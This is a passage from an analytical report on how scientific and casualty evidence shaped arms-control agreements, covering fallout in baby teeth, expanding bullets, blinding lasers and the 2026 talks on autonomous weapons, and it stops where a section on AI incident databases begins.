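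Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, described the findings to the Senate in August 1963. The treaty's text was final by then, but it still needed the Senate's consent. Commoner later recalled that parents had flooded senators with letters, and that the writers' knowledge impressed the senators, since they could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. Commoner was a leading organiser and hardly neutral, but his account fits the timing better than the claim that the tooth findings brought about the treaty.

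### How Kennedy presented fallout

Kennedy announced the agreement on television on 26 July. His *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) gave four reasons to support it, with reduced tension with the Soviet Union first, fallout second, the spread of nuclear weapons third and the arms race fourth. He did not mention the tooth survey or strontium-90, although he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones".

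He conceded that the number of such cases might seem small compared with the number of illnesses from natural causes, but he rejected the comparison, saying that fallout "is not a statistical issue" and that even one death or one malformed baby should concern everyone. This let him argue against fallout without estimating how many people it would harm, a number scientists could not have agreed on. He also objected that the tests polluted the air of countries that had never consented to them.

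### Why the tests moved underground

The treaty, usually called the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy told viewers that it covered only tests "that we ourselves can police". An explosion in the air or sea leaves signs, including fallout, that instruments can detect from far away. An underground test mostly produces a tremor that can resemble a small earthquake, and telling the two apart could require on-site inspections, which the Soviet government did not want.

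The evidence about fallout supported the same boundary, because a bomb that explodes deep in rock puts little or no strontium into milk, though Simon and his colleagues count 14 underground tests in Nevada that released significant radioactivity. A campaign based on children's teeth therefore gave little reason to oppose underground testing. The exemption also meant that the treaty required little military sacrifice, because both sides could keep developing weapons, and they did. States did not adopt a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996.

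The measurements that had supported the treaty could also show how well it was working. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk fell quickly after its peak in 1963 and 1964, even though France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. From 1967 it levelled off at about 9 picocuries per gram of calcium, falling more slowly than it would have from radioactive decay alone, so Rosenthal concluded that new strontium was still arriving. He did not name a source, but the French and Chinese tests were continuing at the time.

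### Why people found the measurements convincing

Parents already knew that milk builds bones and teeth, so the committee only had to explain that the body takes up strontium much as it does calcium. Teeth from children born in 1951 provided a baseline, without which a figure of 0.59 picocuries would have been hard to interpret. Reiss had to collect those teeth before they were lost. Teeth from each later birth year extended the trend, which people could compare with the number of bomb tests. Candidate measures of exposure to AI may also depend on evidence that has to be collected before it disappears.

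The milk survey had shown the same route and an upward trend since the late 1950s, but it didn't measure how much people had absorbed. Project Sunshine had measured children's bones, but in secret and without asking their parents. In St Louis, families donated their children's baby teeth, which almost everyone could picture.

None of this depends on how dangerous the dose was, and the same method can alarm people when there is little danger. The Radiation and Public Health Project, a research group that Mangano directs, later measured strontium-90 in baby teeth near nuclear power plants and linked it to childhood cancer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radiation Protection and the “Tooth Fairy” Issue* replied in 2004 that about 99 per cent of strontium-90 in the environment came from weapons tests, and found "little or no credibility" in the group's studies. The commission regulates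 those plants, but its point about the strontium's source is strong.

### What later studies found

Researchers still have little direct evidence of cancers from ordinary fallout exposure. They mostly estimate them, by applying the risk seen in people who received larger doses, such as survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to the doses that Americans probably received. These are the estimates in the American Scientist article:

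| Effect in the United States | From fallout | Expected without fallout | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancers, from radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests | 49,000 | 400,000 | 12% |
| Leukaemia deaths | 1,800 | 1.5 million | 0.1% |
| All cancers, from radiation outside the body | 22,000 | 60 million | 0.04% |

An increase of a tenth of a per cent is too small to show up in any cancer register. Even the thyroid figure has an uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000. Other methods give very different totals. The economist Keith Meyers estimated between 395,000 and 695,000 extra American deaths from all causes from 1951 to 1973.

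Radioactive iodine, not strontium-90, causes thyroid cancer, the largest effect in the table. The iodine also reached children through milk, but half of it decays in eight days, so none was left by the time a tooth fell out. Strontium-90 was a good sign that fallout was reaching children, but probably not what harmed them most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the worldwide average dose from strontium-90 in food and drink since 1945 at 9.7 millirem, against about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. St Louis children in the early 1960s received more than that 9.7 millirem average.

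In 2001 Washington University found tens of thousands of the survey's untested teeth in a storage bunker and gave them to Mangano's group. Better instruments could now measure strontium-90 in a single tooth. *Elevated in vivo strontium-90 from nuclear weapons test fallout among cancer decedents* (Mangano and Sherman, 2011) compared 97 teeth from donors who had developed cancer with 194 from healthy donors. Teeth from donors who had died of cancer had 2.22 times as much strontium-90 as the healthy group's, but teeth from cancer survivors did not differ significantly from the healthy group's.

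The result for the dead rests on very few people. Alvarez and Mangano describe comparing 20 incisors with 40. The result is also odd, because if strontium had caused the cancers, the survivors should have had raised levels too. The paper's abstract labels the 2.22 an odds ratio, but Medical Xpress' *Study of baby teeth yields new findings on nuclear fallout* (2009) reported the same result as 122 per cent more strontium. The figure therefore seems to compare average levels and does not mean that exposed children were twice as likely to die. As of 2021 nobody had tried to replicate the study.

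Mangano, Gaus and colleagues later reported higher recent cancer mortality in several high-fallout areas than in the states with the least fallout (*Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*, 2023). They called the finding preliminary, and these areas also differ from the low-fallout states in many other ways, including smoking and income. About 100,000 of the teeth remain untested and still contain roughly a fifth of their original strontium-90.

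## Expanding bullets and blinding lasers: bans based on tests and medical forecasts

Scientists measured fallout that was already in the St Louis children's bodies, but governments have also banned weapons on evidence that involved few victims or none. In 1899 they prohibited bullets that expand inside the body, after a German surgeon had fired similar bullets into dead animals. In 1995 they prohibited lasers built to blind people, based on the effects that eye specialists and psychiatrists expected.

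### The bullet from Dum Dum

Soldiers had long fired soft lead bullets, which flatten when they hit a body. By the 1890s armies had adopted smaller-bore rifles that spun the bullet so fast that bare lead clogged the barrel. Manufacturers therefore wrapped the lead in a hard metal jacket. A jacketed bullet kept its shape and often left a narrow wound. After an 1895 campaign in Chitral, on India's north-west frontier, British officers complained that it drilled through bones without breaking them. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate to the 1899 peace conference at The Hague, described a man in India who had been hit by five of these bullets and still walked a considerable distance to a British hospital.

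The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made bullets with a little lead exposed at the tip so that they would spread on impact. The army in Britain adopted a different bullet, with a small cavity in the nose. The government said it had rejected another design because it caused worse wounds. British troops fired expanding bullets in India and, in 1898, in the Sudan. Finabel (2026), a paper from a Brussels organisation for cooperation between European armies, mentions reports of large, torn wounds with heavy damage to bone. Press coverage caused an outcry in Europe.

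Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen, fired bullets with exposed lead tips into animal carcasses to test their effect, and published the results in a surgical journal in 1898. Even Ardagh called the wounds frightful. Friedrich von Esmarch, an eminent surgeon in Kiel, cited the experiments when he appealed to the delegates at The Hague for a ban. The Russian tsar's programme for the conference had not included expanding bullets, but the Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue.

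Ardagh objected that von Bruns had tested the wrong bullet. The test bullet's lead point stuck out beyond the jacket by about the width of the bullet, while the Dum Dum bullet had only a little bare lead. A bullet with more bare lead flattens more and makes a bigger wound. British commentators identified the test bullets as a type that big-game hunters used in East Africa, and the surgeon Alexander Ogston described them as soft-nosed Mauser bullets made in Germany.

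This was a good objection. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia replied that the two bullets were similar and that two wars had shown the British one to be cruel, but he presented no cases. Captain William Crozier of the United States complained that the conference was condemning the Dum Dum bullet without evidence.

Britain could have answered von Bruns by publishing a test of its own bullets beside his, but the Secretary of State for India told Parliament on 5 June that he saw no reason to question the Indian government about the bullet. He did promise reports of the experiments. Britain then prepared a declaration for the conference's July session, citing British experiments in which the wounds were no worse than those from older, larger bullets. The delegation later withdrew its request to include the declaration in the minutes.

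The mismatch weakened the case against the Dum Dum bullet more than the case for a general rule. Nobody at The Hague denied that an expanding bullet did more damage than a jacketed one of the same size, since that was why Britain had made it. The delegates disagreed about whether soldiers needed the extra damage, and tests on carcasses could not show how hard a bullet must hit to stop a charging man. The British evidence on that question was mostly anecdotal. Jonkheer van Karnebeek, a Dutch delegate, said that Dutch troops fighting in the colonies were satisfied with their jacketed bullet, which could reach an enemy behind a stockade.

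Ogston also argued that much of a bullet's destructive power comes from its weight and speed, so other armies' fast jacketed bullets caused terrible wounds too. In an 1899 editorial reprinted in *Today in AFJ History* (2013), the American editor William Conant Church repeated a claim that Russia's newest bullet was crueller than the British one. A fair test would have compared all the bullets then in service. The test of the M85 bomblet in Norway made the weapon look safer than it later proved in Lebanon, while von Bruns's test probably made the British bullet look worse than it was. In both cases, the people who relied on the test had not shown that it matched the weapon's real use.

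### Who the 1899 rule protected

Ardagh also argued that British soldiers needed the bullet against "savage" enemies, who would not stop when a jacketed bullet hit them. Other delegates were shocked, and a Russian called the idea contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Yet the declaration they adopted applied only to wars between the states that joined it. In a private meeting on 8 July, van Karnebeek urged the British to accept it because they could go on using the bullet in colonial wars. Esmarch had also found such use "perhaps, excusable". The rule therefore did not protect the people whom British soldiers had been shooting with expanding bullets. Most of the governments that supported it also had little to give up, since few armies other than Britain's used the bullets.

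The committee approved the text on 22 June by 20 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. (The introduction to Church's editorial gives 22 to 2, which is probably the later vote in the full conference.) On 27 June John Dillon, an Irish member of parliament, asked in the House of Commons whether Ardagh had been speaking for the government, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

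Crozier proposed an amendment to ban any bullet that did more than put a man out of action. The declaration describes how a bullet is made, and prohibits bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose jacket has cuts in it or does not cover the whole core. Crozier warned that designers could obey this and still make something worse, for example a bullet that turned end over end in the body. The conference decided by 17 votes to 8 not to vote on his proposal before the declaration, and never voted on the amendment.

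Crozier was partly right. Before the First World War, Germany introduced a pointed, fully jacketed bullet that tended to tumble in the body. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, conclude that following the declaration's strict wording does not always prevent the very large wounds it was meant to prevent. But anyone can check a bullet's jacket by looking at it, while Crozier's rule would have required a medical argument about every new bullet.

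The rule has lasted. Britain went back to jacketed bullets for the Boer War, which began that October, and joined the declaration in August 1907 (FCDO 1907, a British foreign ministry treaty paper). Coupland and Loye knew of allegations that states had broken the rule but of no proven case. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes using such bullets a war crime, and in 2010 its members extended this to civil wars. The United States still does not accept a specific ban on expanding bullets. Its military manual treats them as unlawful only if calculated to cause superfluous injury, partly because nobody presented evidence of needless cruelty in 1899. A better experiment might not have changed the American vote, but it would have removed that argument, which the Pentagon was still using more than a century later.

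### A forecast of blindness

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it unlawful to use lasers against people. They failed because a few interested states objected and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by the ICRC lawyer who edited the organization's book on the subject. The ICRC began to read military magazines, which described vehicle-mounted lasers and laser rifles that seemed intended both to destroy sensors and to hit soldiers' eyes. Its president recalled this in his opening address to the last of four expert meetings, published as *Proceedings of the Round Table*.

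At the first meeting, in June 1989, engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers considered whether armies were likely to make the weapon in large numbers. A year later, specialists in lasers and the eye examined the technical and medical details. In November 1990, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the results. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW.

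The ICRC published the full findings in 1993 as *Blinding Weapons* and sent the book to every state. It also reprinted the opposing argument, a US Army legal opinion also available as the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*.

The forecast started from the way an eye focuses light. ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of questions and answers from the mid-1990s, states that the eye concentrates light between 100,000 and 500,000 times on the retina, the layer at the back that detects it. Simple geometry gives about the same range. In the dark a pupil opens to about 7 millimetres, and the eye can focus a laser beam to a spot roughly 0.01 to 0.02 millimetres across. The concentration is the ratio of the two areas:

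(7 / 0.02)² ≈ 120,000

(7 / 0.01)² = 490,000

A laser beam too weak to hurt the skin can destroy part of the retina in a millionth of a second, long before anyone can blink. It often hits the macula, the central area that people use to read and recognise faces, because the eye focuses whatever a person is looking at onto that area.

The ICRC's experts knew of no remedy once a laser had destroyed the central retina. Surgery could sometimes help with damage nearer the edge, but only within about 48 hours and in a sterile operating theatre with specialised equipment. Robin Coupland writes in an article available from the physicians' group IPPNW (2023) that even the best eye centres could not treat the retinal bleeding that lasers cause. Goggles did not solve the problem either, because they block only the wavelengths they are made for, and a laser can switch between several within a second.

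Later accidents fit the medical forecast. *Retinal injuries in seven teenage boys from the same handheld laser* cites a 2017 review that found 111 patients with such injuries in the medical literature. *Retinal injury from a laser skin resurfacing device during medical tourism* describes a 29-year-old woman who had perfect eyesight before a beautician in Vietnam lost control of a laser. One stray pulse destroyed the central vision in her right eye, and four days later she could only count fingers with that eye.

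Predicting how many people lasers would injure was harder. The ICRC paper gives no total, and any total would have depended on how many armies bought the weapon and how they used it. The paper argues instead that a rifle-sized laser would spread quickly, and that a soldier could sweep a crowd from a kilometre away with a beam half a metre wide. It also points out that about 60 per cent of war casualties recover fully, but people blinded by a laser would not. This comparison supports the claim that the injury is unusually severe, however many people suffer it.

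The ICRC rejected the argument that blinding is kinder than killing, saying that soldiers would use lasers as well as guns. A soldier can't tell from a distance whether an enemy is blind, so he would probably shoot him anyway. The ICRC therefore expected just as many deaths and many more blind survivors. That seems likely for infantry fighting, though nobody could test it.

The paper's account of life after blindness is less careful. It says that sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of sensory stimulation, a figure that is hard to measure, and that blindness leaves people virtually unable to work or live independently, though many blind people do both. But the experts were concerned with sudden blindness, which often brings severe depression, and they noted that no artificial device can replace lost sight. The Blinded Veterans Association and the World Blind Union supported a ban.

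### The weapons appear

The forecast persuaded governments only slowly. The CCW review conference was mainly about landmines, and most delegations did not want distractions. Sweden had to press hard to have new protocols considered. In September 1994 the ICRC produced an eight-page brochure that was easier to use than the book, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed one. The campaign against mines also helped, because the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a laser ban in resolutions about mines.

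That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. In its leaflet, the company said a major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser programmes. The military described them all as ways of disrupting sights, binoculars and sensors, but the group concluded that all ten could apparently blind people too. The furthest along was the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. The news agency IPS mentioned reports that American forces had already taken such lasers to the Gulf War and Somalia.

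Doswald-Beck thinks these disclosures helped because many ministries had believed that the weapon was far off, if it was coming at all. The medical evidence had shown that the injury would be terrible, and the leaflet and the list of programmes showed that a weapon that could cause it was about to go on sale.

She also credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting a high-level study in the Pentagon. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry asking for a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the army received approval on 31 August to contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted system. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and backed negotiations on a treaty. In *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Arkin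 (1995) called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

The order of events suggests that the medical case persuaded the 25 countries, and that the evidence about weapons, together with pressure from Congress, persuaded the United States. Doswald-Beck took part in the campaign, so she may overrate its effect. But the American concession is strong evidence that it had one, because the United States could have blocked the protocol under the consensus rule.

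### What the protocol bans

The conference gave the protocol only four half-day sessions, and much of the final wording follows Perry's statement. States may not use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The ICRC insisted on including weapons with several functions because France had read "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have let a maker escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but the proposal failed after four objected that inspectors would have to verify compliance.

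Sweden and the ICRC had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding with any laser. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder, a laser that measures distance, would face war crimes charges. The protocol therefore requires states only to take "all feasible precautions" with other lasers, including training. It doesn't cover blindness that is a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception cannot excuse firing at someone who is looking through binoculars, since the beam blinds the person without damaging the binoculars.

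Delegates could override medical advice, as they did when defining blindness. Some wanted a number and chose eyesight worse than 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. John Marshall, a leading specialist on lasers and the eye, told them that this scale measures blurring, as with cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. He suggested describing the disability instead. The delegates included both the number and a description. One delegation said that its weapons designers also needed the figure.

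### Whether lasers prove that early bans work

Campaigners often cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before anyone uses it, most recently in the debate on autonomous weapons. Doswald-Beck called it the first such ban since explosive bullets in 1868, but an 1899 Hague declaration also prohibited projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, voted against the declaration because no such shell was in practical use and nobody knew what one would do. The declaration covered only projectiles, so it did not apply when German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915. Both sides later fired gas shells in huge numbers. An early ban can therefore fail once armies believe the weapon could help them win.

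Blinding lasers were easier to ban. Apart from the United States and China, Human Rights Watch could name only five countries that had allegedly researched them, and Britain had already removed a laser for dazzling pilots from its warships. The extra military utility was modest, because a soldier with a rifle can already put an enemy out of action. The protocol also asked states to give up only one use of lasers. It did not restrict detection, targeting or measuring range, the uses for which Perry called lasers "absolutely vital" to American forces.

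Governments did give up something, however. Norinco was already marketing its weapon, and the US Army had just ordered prototypes of its own. On 5 October 1995 the Pentagon told the army to stop the programme, although it had always presented the system as a weapon against optics, which the protocol arguably allows. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its laser from the market. This suggests that states can stop a weapon while companies are preparing to make it, if it offers little they cannot get in another way. The protocol does not show that they would do the same for a weapon they expected to need.

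### Dazzlers

The ban took effect on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). No army has openly fielded a laser designed to blind people since then. Armies have instead adopted dazzlers, which are meant to overwhelm someone's sight briefly. American soldiers in Iraq pointed them at drivers who approached checkpoints too fast. The ICRC had been too pessimistic about whether armies would find a use for dazzlers. It had thought that dazzling people reliably in war was almost impossible, because the energy needed to dazzle is so close to the energy that blinds.

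The physical risk it described is real, though. A laser beam widens as it travels, so it is more concentrated close to the source. If its width is proportional to distance, someone 250 metres away receives 16 times as much energy on each square millimetre as someone a kilometre away. A setting that only dazzles someone at a kilometre may permanently injure someone at 250 metres.

Most recent disputes concern China. In 2018 the Pentagon complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a green laser in the South China Sea. China replied that its crew had used the light to measure distance and speed. China and the Philippines were both parties to the protocol, but it bans weapons designed to cause permanent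 blindness, and the sailors recovered their sight.

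## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks without a treaty

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have had less success in the CCW than campaigners for the laser ban. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, according to a Red Cross and Red Crescent workshop report (RCRC Conference, 2022). In November 2026 they again put off deciding whether rules on these weapons should be binding. Meanwhile, armies have added autonomous functions to a growing number of their weapons, but nobody has managed to compile a list of the people such weapons have killed.

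### What makes a weapon autonomous

UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage (attack) targets without human intervention. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper, uses nearly the same wording. The Pentagon's definition, which Sari (2026) quotes, adds "once activated". A person still launches the weapon and chooses what kind of target it may attack, such as a vehicle with the outline of a tank. Software compares that description with the sensor data, and the weapon attacks when they match. The person who launched it may not know which target it will hit, or when.

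| System | Who picks the individual target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | An operator watching video | No |
| Drone that locks on to a target for the last stretch of its flight | An operator, before the lock | Usually not |
| Software that recommends targets | Software proposes, a person approves | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically | Software | Yes |
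| Drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches | Software | Yes |

The definition is broad. It covers the automatic guns that navies have used against missiles for decades and, read literally, even a buried mine. It doesn't require AI, and using AI doesn't by itself make a system an autonomous weapon. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* gives the example of a computer vision system that points out objects to a human operator but cannot act against them. In a legal paper, the ICRC (2026) is less concerned with the older, tightly limited uses than with a recent loosening of the limits on where armies use these weapons and against what.

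### The arguments for and against new law

The legal argument is that commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage before an attack, and can hardly do so without knowing what the weapon will strike or where. The ethical argument is that nobody should let a machine decide to kill, even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018. The remaining arguments are forecasts. The ICRC expects the weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals, and Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use them too (*A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025).

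None of this depends much on past strikes. The ICRC appeals to experience once, in answering the promise that new technology will make war more humane. It observes that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair reply, but it does not separate the effect of autonomy from that of ordinary bombing.

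The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Autonomous guns on warships would presumably still be allowed.

Russia opposes a treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the CCW's expert group, it argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for example by helping weapons hit their intended targets and by making munitions destroy themselves if they miss. This may be true, but the makers of the M85 bomblet made a similar claim about its self-destruct device, and it took a field study in Lebanon to show how often the device failed. Nobody outside the armed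 forces has comparable data on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts these weapons, so the two sides are closer on that point than their speeches suggest. They disagree about whether the law is specific enough to stop an army from using a weapon whose behaviour it can't predict.

### Why the strikes are hard to count

Surgeons could recognise mine injuries because buried mines wound legs in a distinctive way, but an autonomous drone leaves no distinctive wound. It may carry the same warhead as a piloted drone, and it is often the same aircraft, because many models can fly in either mode. The difference is a software setting, and the explosion may destroy the memory that recorded it.

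Witnesses can't see whether an operator was watching through the drone's camera. Radio monitoring might help, but a missing control signal doesn't prove that a drone had no pilot, because both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that a person steers through a hair-thin optical fibre. Armies know which mode they used, but they don't publish their settings because an enemy could use them to work out how to avoid an attack.

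A recorder therefore needs evidence other than wounds and wreckage, such as the drone's log, the software version, the orders, or the crew's testimony. Even then, it is hard to define what counts as a case. An operator who releases a drone over a road that only enemy tanks are using has, in a sense, chosen the target, but if a school bus then drives onto the road and the drone hits it, the software chose the bus.

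### The Libya report

The best-known claim that a weapon attacked people autonomously comes from a UN Security Council panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. Its March 2021 report described fighting a year earlier, when forces of the government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and dives at its target. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

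When journalists noticed the passage that May, many reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time. However, the panel did not describe a particular strike by a Kargu-2 or say that one had killed anybody. It also wrote that the soldiers had been "remotely engaged", which suggests an operator. The lack of a data link does not prove much, because many ordinary missiles need no link after launch once a person has picked the target. The word "find" implies that the drone did the searching, but the panel did not publish evidence that anyone had used it that way.

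The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous features. In June 2021 its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had a commercial reason to deny the story, and his account of how the drone is meant to work did not prove what a crew in Libya had done.

The gap exists because the panel was looking for breaches of the embargo, and remains of a Kargu-2 on Libyan soil were enough to establish one, whatever mode the drone had been in. Only a few lines of its report, which was more than 500 pages long, dealt with autonomy. It is reasonable to conclude that a weapon advertised as capable of autonomous attack was in Libya, and that its crews may have used that capability.

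### Ukraine and Gaza

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger on what the weapons can do. Jamming cuts the link between many drones and their pilots, so manufacturers have added software that keeps a drone on a target after the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit that once needed five to ten drones per hit would need fewer than two. The estimate is rough, but even half that improvement would greatly help an army short of drones and pilots.

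A person still picks the target in that arrangement, but a few reports describe more autonomy. In 2023 the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out attacks without human involvement on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its examination of a Russian drone, the V2U, and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself using a commercial computer module. Neither source is independent, since the company sells the drone it described and the agency belongs to a party to the war. The V2U's components are good evidence of computing power on board, but they do not show whether a person or the drone chose the target in any one attack.

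As of March 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* stated that there were "not yet verified reports" of weapons choosing targets and attacking without human approval. This is credible because such a report would help the campaign. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported a joint statement of August 2026 in which Guterres and the ICRC's president still described the autonomous targeting of people as a line the world was "dangerously close" to crossing. Two months earlier, the ICRC's advocacy paper had called autonomous weapons "already a reality". The joint statement and the paper can both be right, because the paper's definition includes weapons that attack only objects.

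In Gaza the main evidence concerns software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had described a system called Lavender, which marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts examined every target independently. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help pick close to 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

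If the officers' accounts are accurate, a 20-second check is human control in name only. But a person approved each strike, so under the definition above these deaths would not appear in a count of autonomous attacks. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave out the military use of AI for which there is the most testimony.

### September and November 2026

From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked on the elements of a possible instrument under its first three-year mandate. In March, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said states would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty, according to Al-Monitor (2026). States struggled to agree even on non-binding wording.

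The group finished its text in September. According to the Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the last day. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review targets selected by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch noted that references to traceability, which would help investigators determine how a system reached a targeting decision, were also removed. But the text kept the statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. The Netherlands called the result a milestone, while campaigners objected that it left out weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

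The Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 30 days of negotiation over 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in 2027. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights.

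According to Løvold's account of the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up their wording one phrase at a time. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and by about two in the morning the text left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether it will be legally binding once they have a draft, and any state can block a binding one.

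Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the foreign ministry argued that all the main military powers had accepted the need for an instrument despite their political tensions, and that the need for consensus had ruled out the binding mandate most states wanted. It admitted that the main work was still to come. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The Swiss were probably right that they could not have got more at the conference, but their text gives little of what the ICRC thought the parties needed to agree, since a similar group has already spent three years on a similar task.

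### What explains the outcome

The consensus rule is the most direct cause of the lack of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, although Jurist describes the same count as states that support a binding text or are open to one. Under the two-thirds rule used for the mine ban, a treaty mandate would have needed 86 votes from the 128 parties. The 98 states could have passed one if all of them are parties and would have voted yes.

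The consensus rule lets a state object, but military utility best explains why the objectors did so. A weapon that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link is far more useful in Ukraine than a blinding laser would have been to an infantry unit that already had rifles. The United States gave up blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule, with almost no victims on record, so it is hard to argue that missing casualty evidence decided the outcome in 2026.

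The missing evidence probably matters more to the states that want a treaty. They could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as the opponents of mines and cluster munitions did. In den Bosch warned in March that some might, according to Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin, but so far they have stayed. The states that broke away earlier could show hesitant parliaments amputees and unexploded bomblets. Supporters of this treaty have mostly legal arguments, at a time when five European states have just left the mine ban because they fear Russia.

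Better documentation could help them even if most strikes remain unexplained. Casualty recorders could note who chose the target in each drone strike and enter "unknown" where they can't tell, as Landmine Monitor does for types of device. Investigators who recover a drone could copy its memory before anyone wipes it. A few dozen well-documented attacks might be enough to test an army's assurance that its crews stay in control, much as 42 duds at three sites in Lebanon were enough to discredit a claimed failure rate. The most useful records are armies' own logs. A duty of traceability would have given investigators a reason to ask for those logs, but the September text no longer mentions one.

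## AI incident databases compared with casualty records

People who record harm from AI systems rarely see the systems' logs, even outside the armed forces. They depend mainly on journalists, much like the projects that count war casualties from news reports. The best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AIAAIC repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

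### How the four collections work

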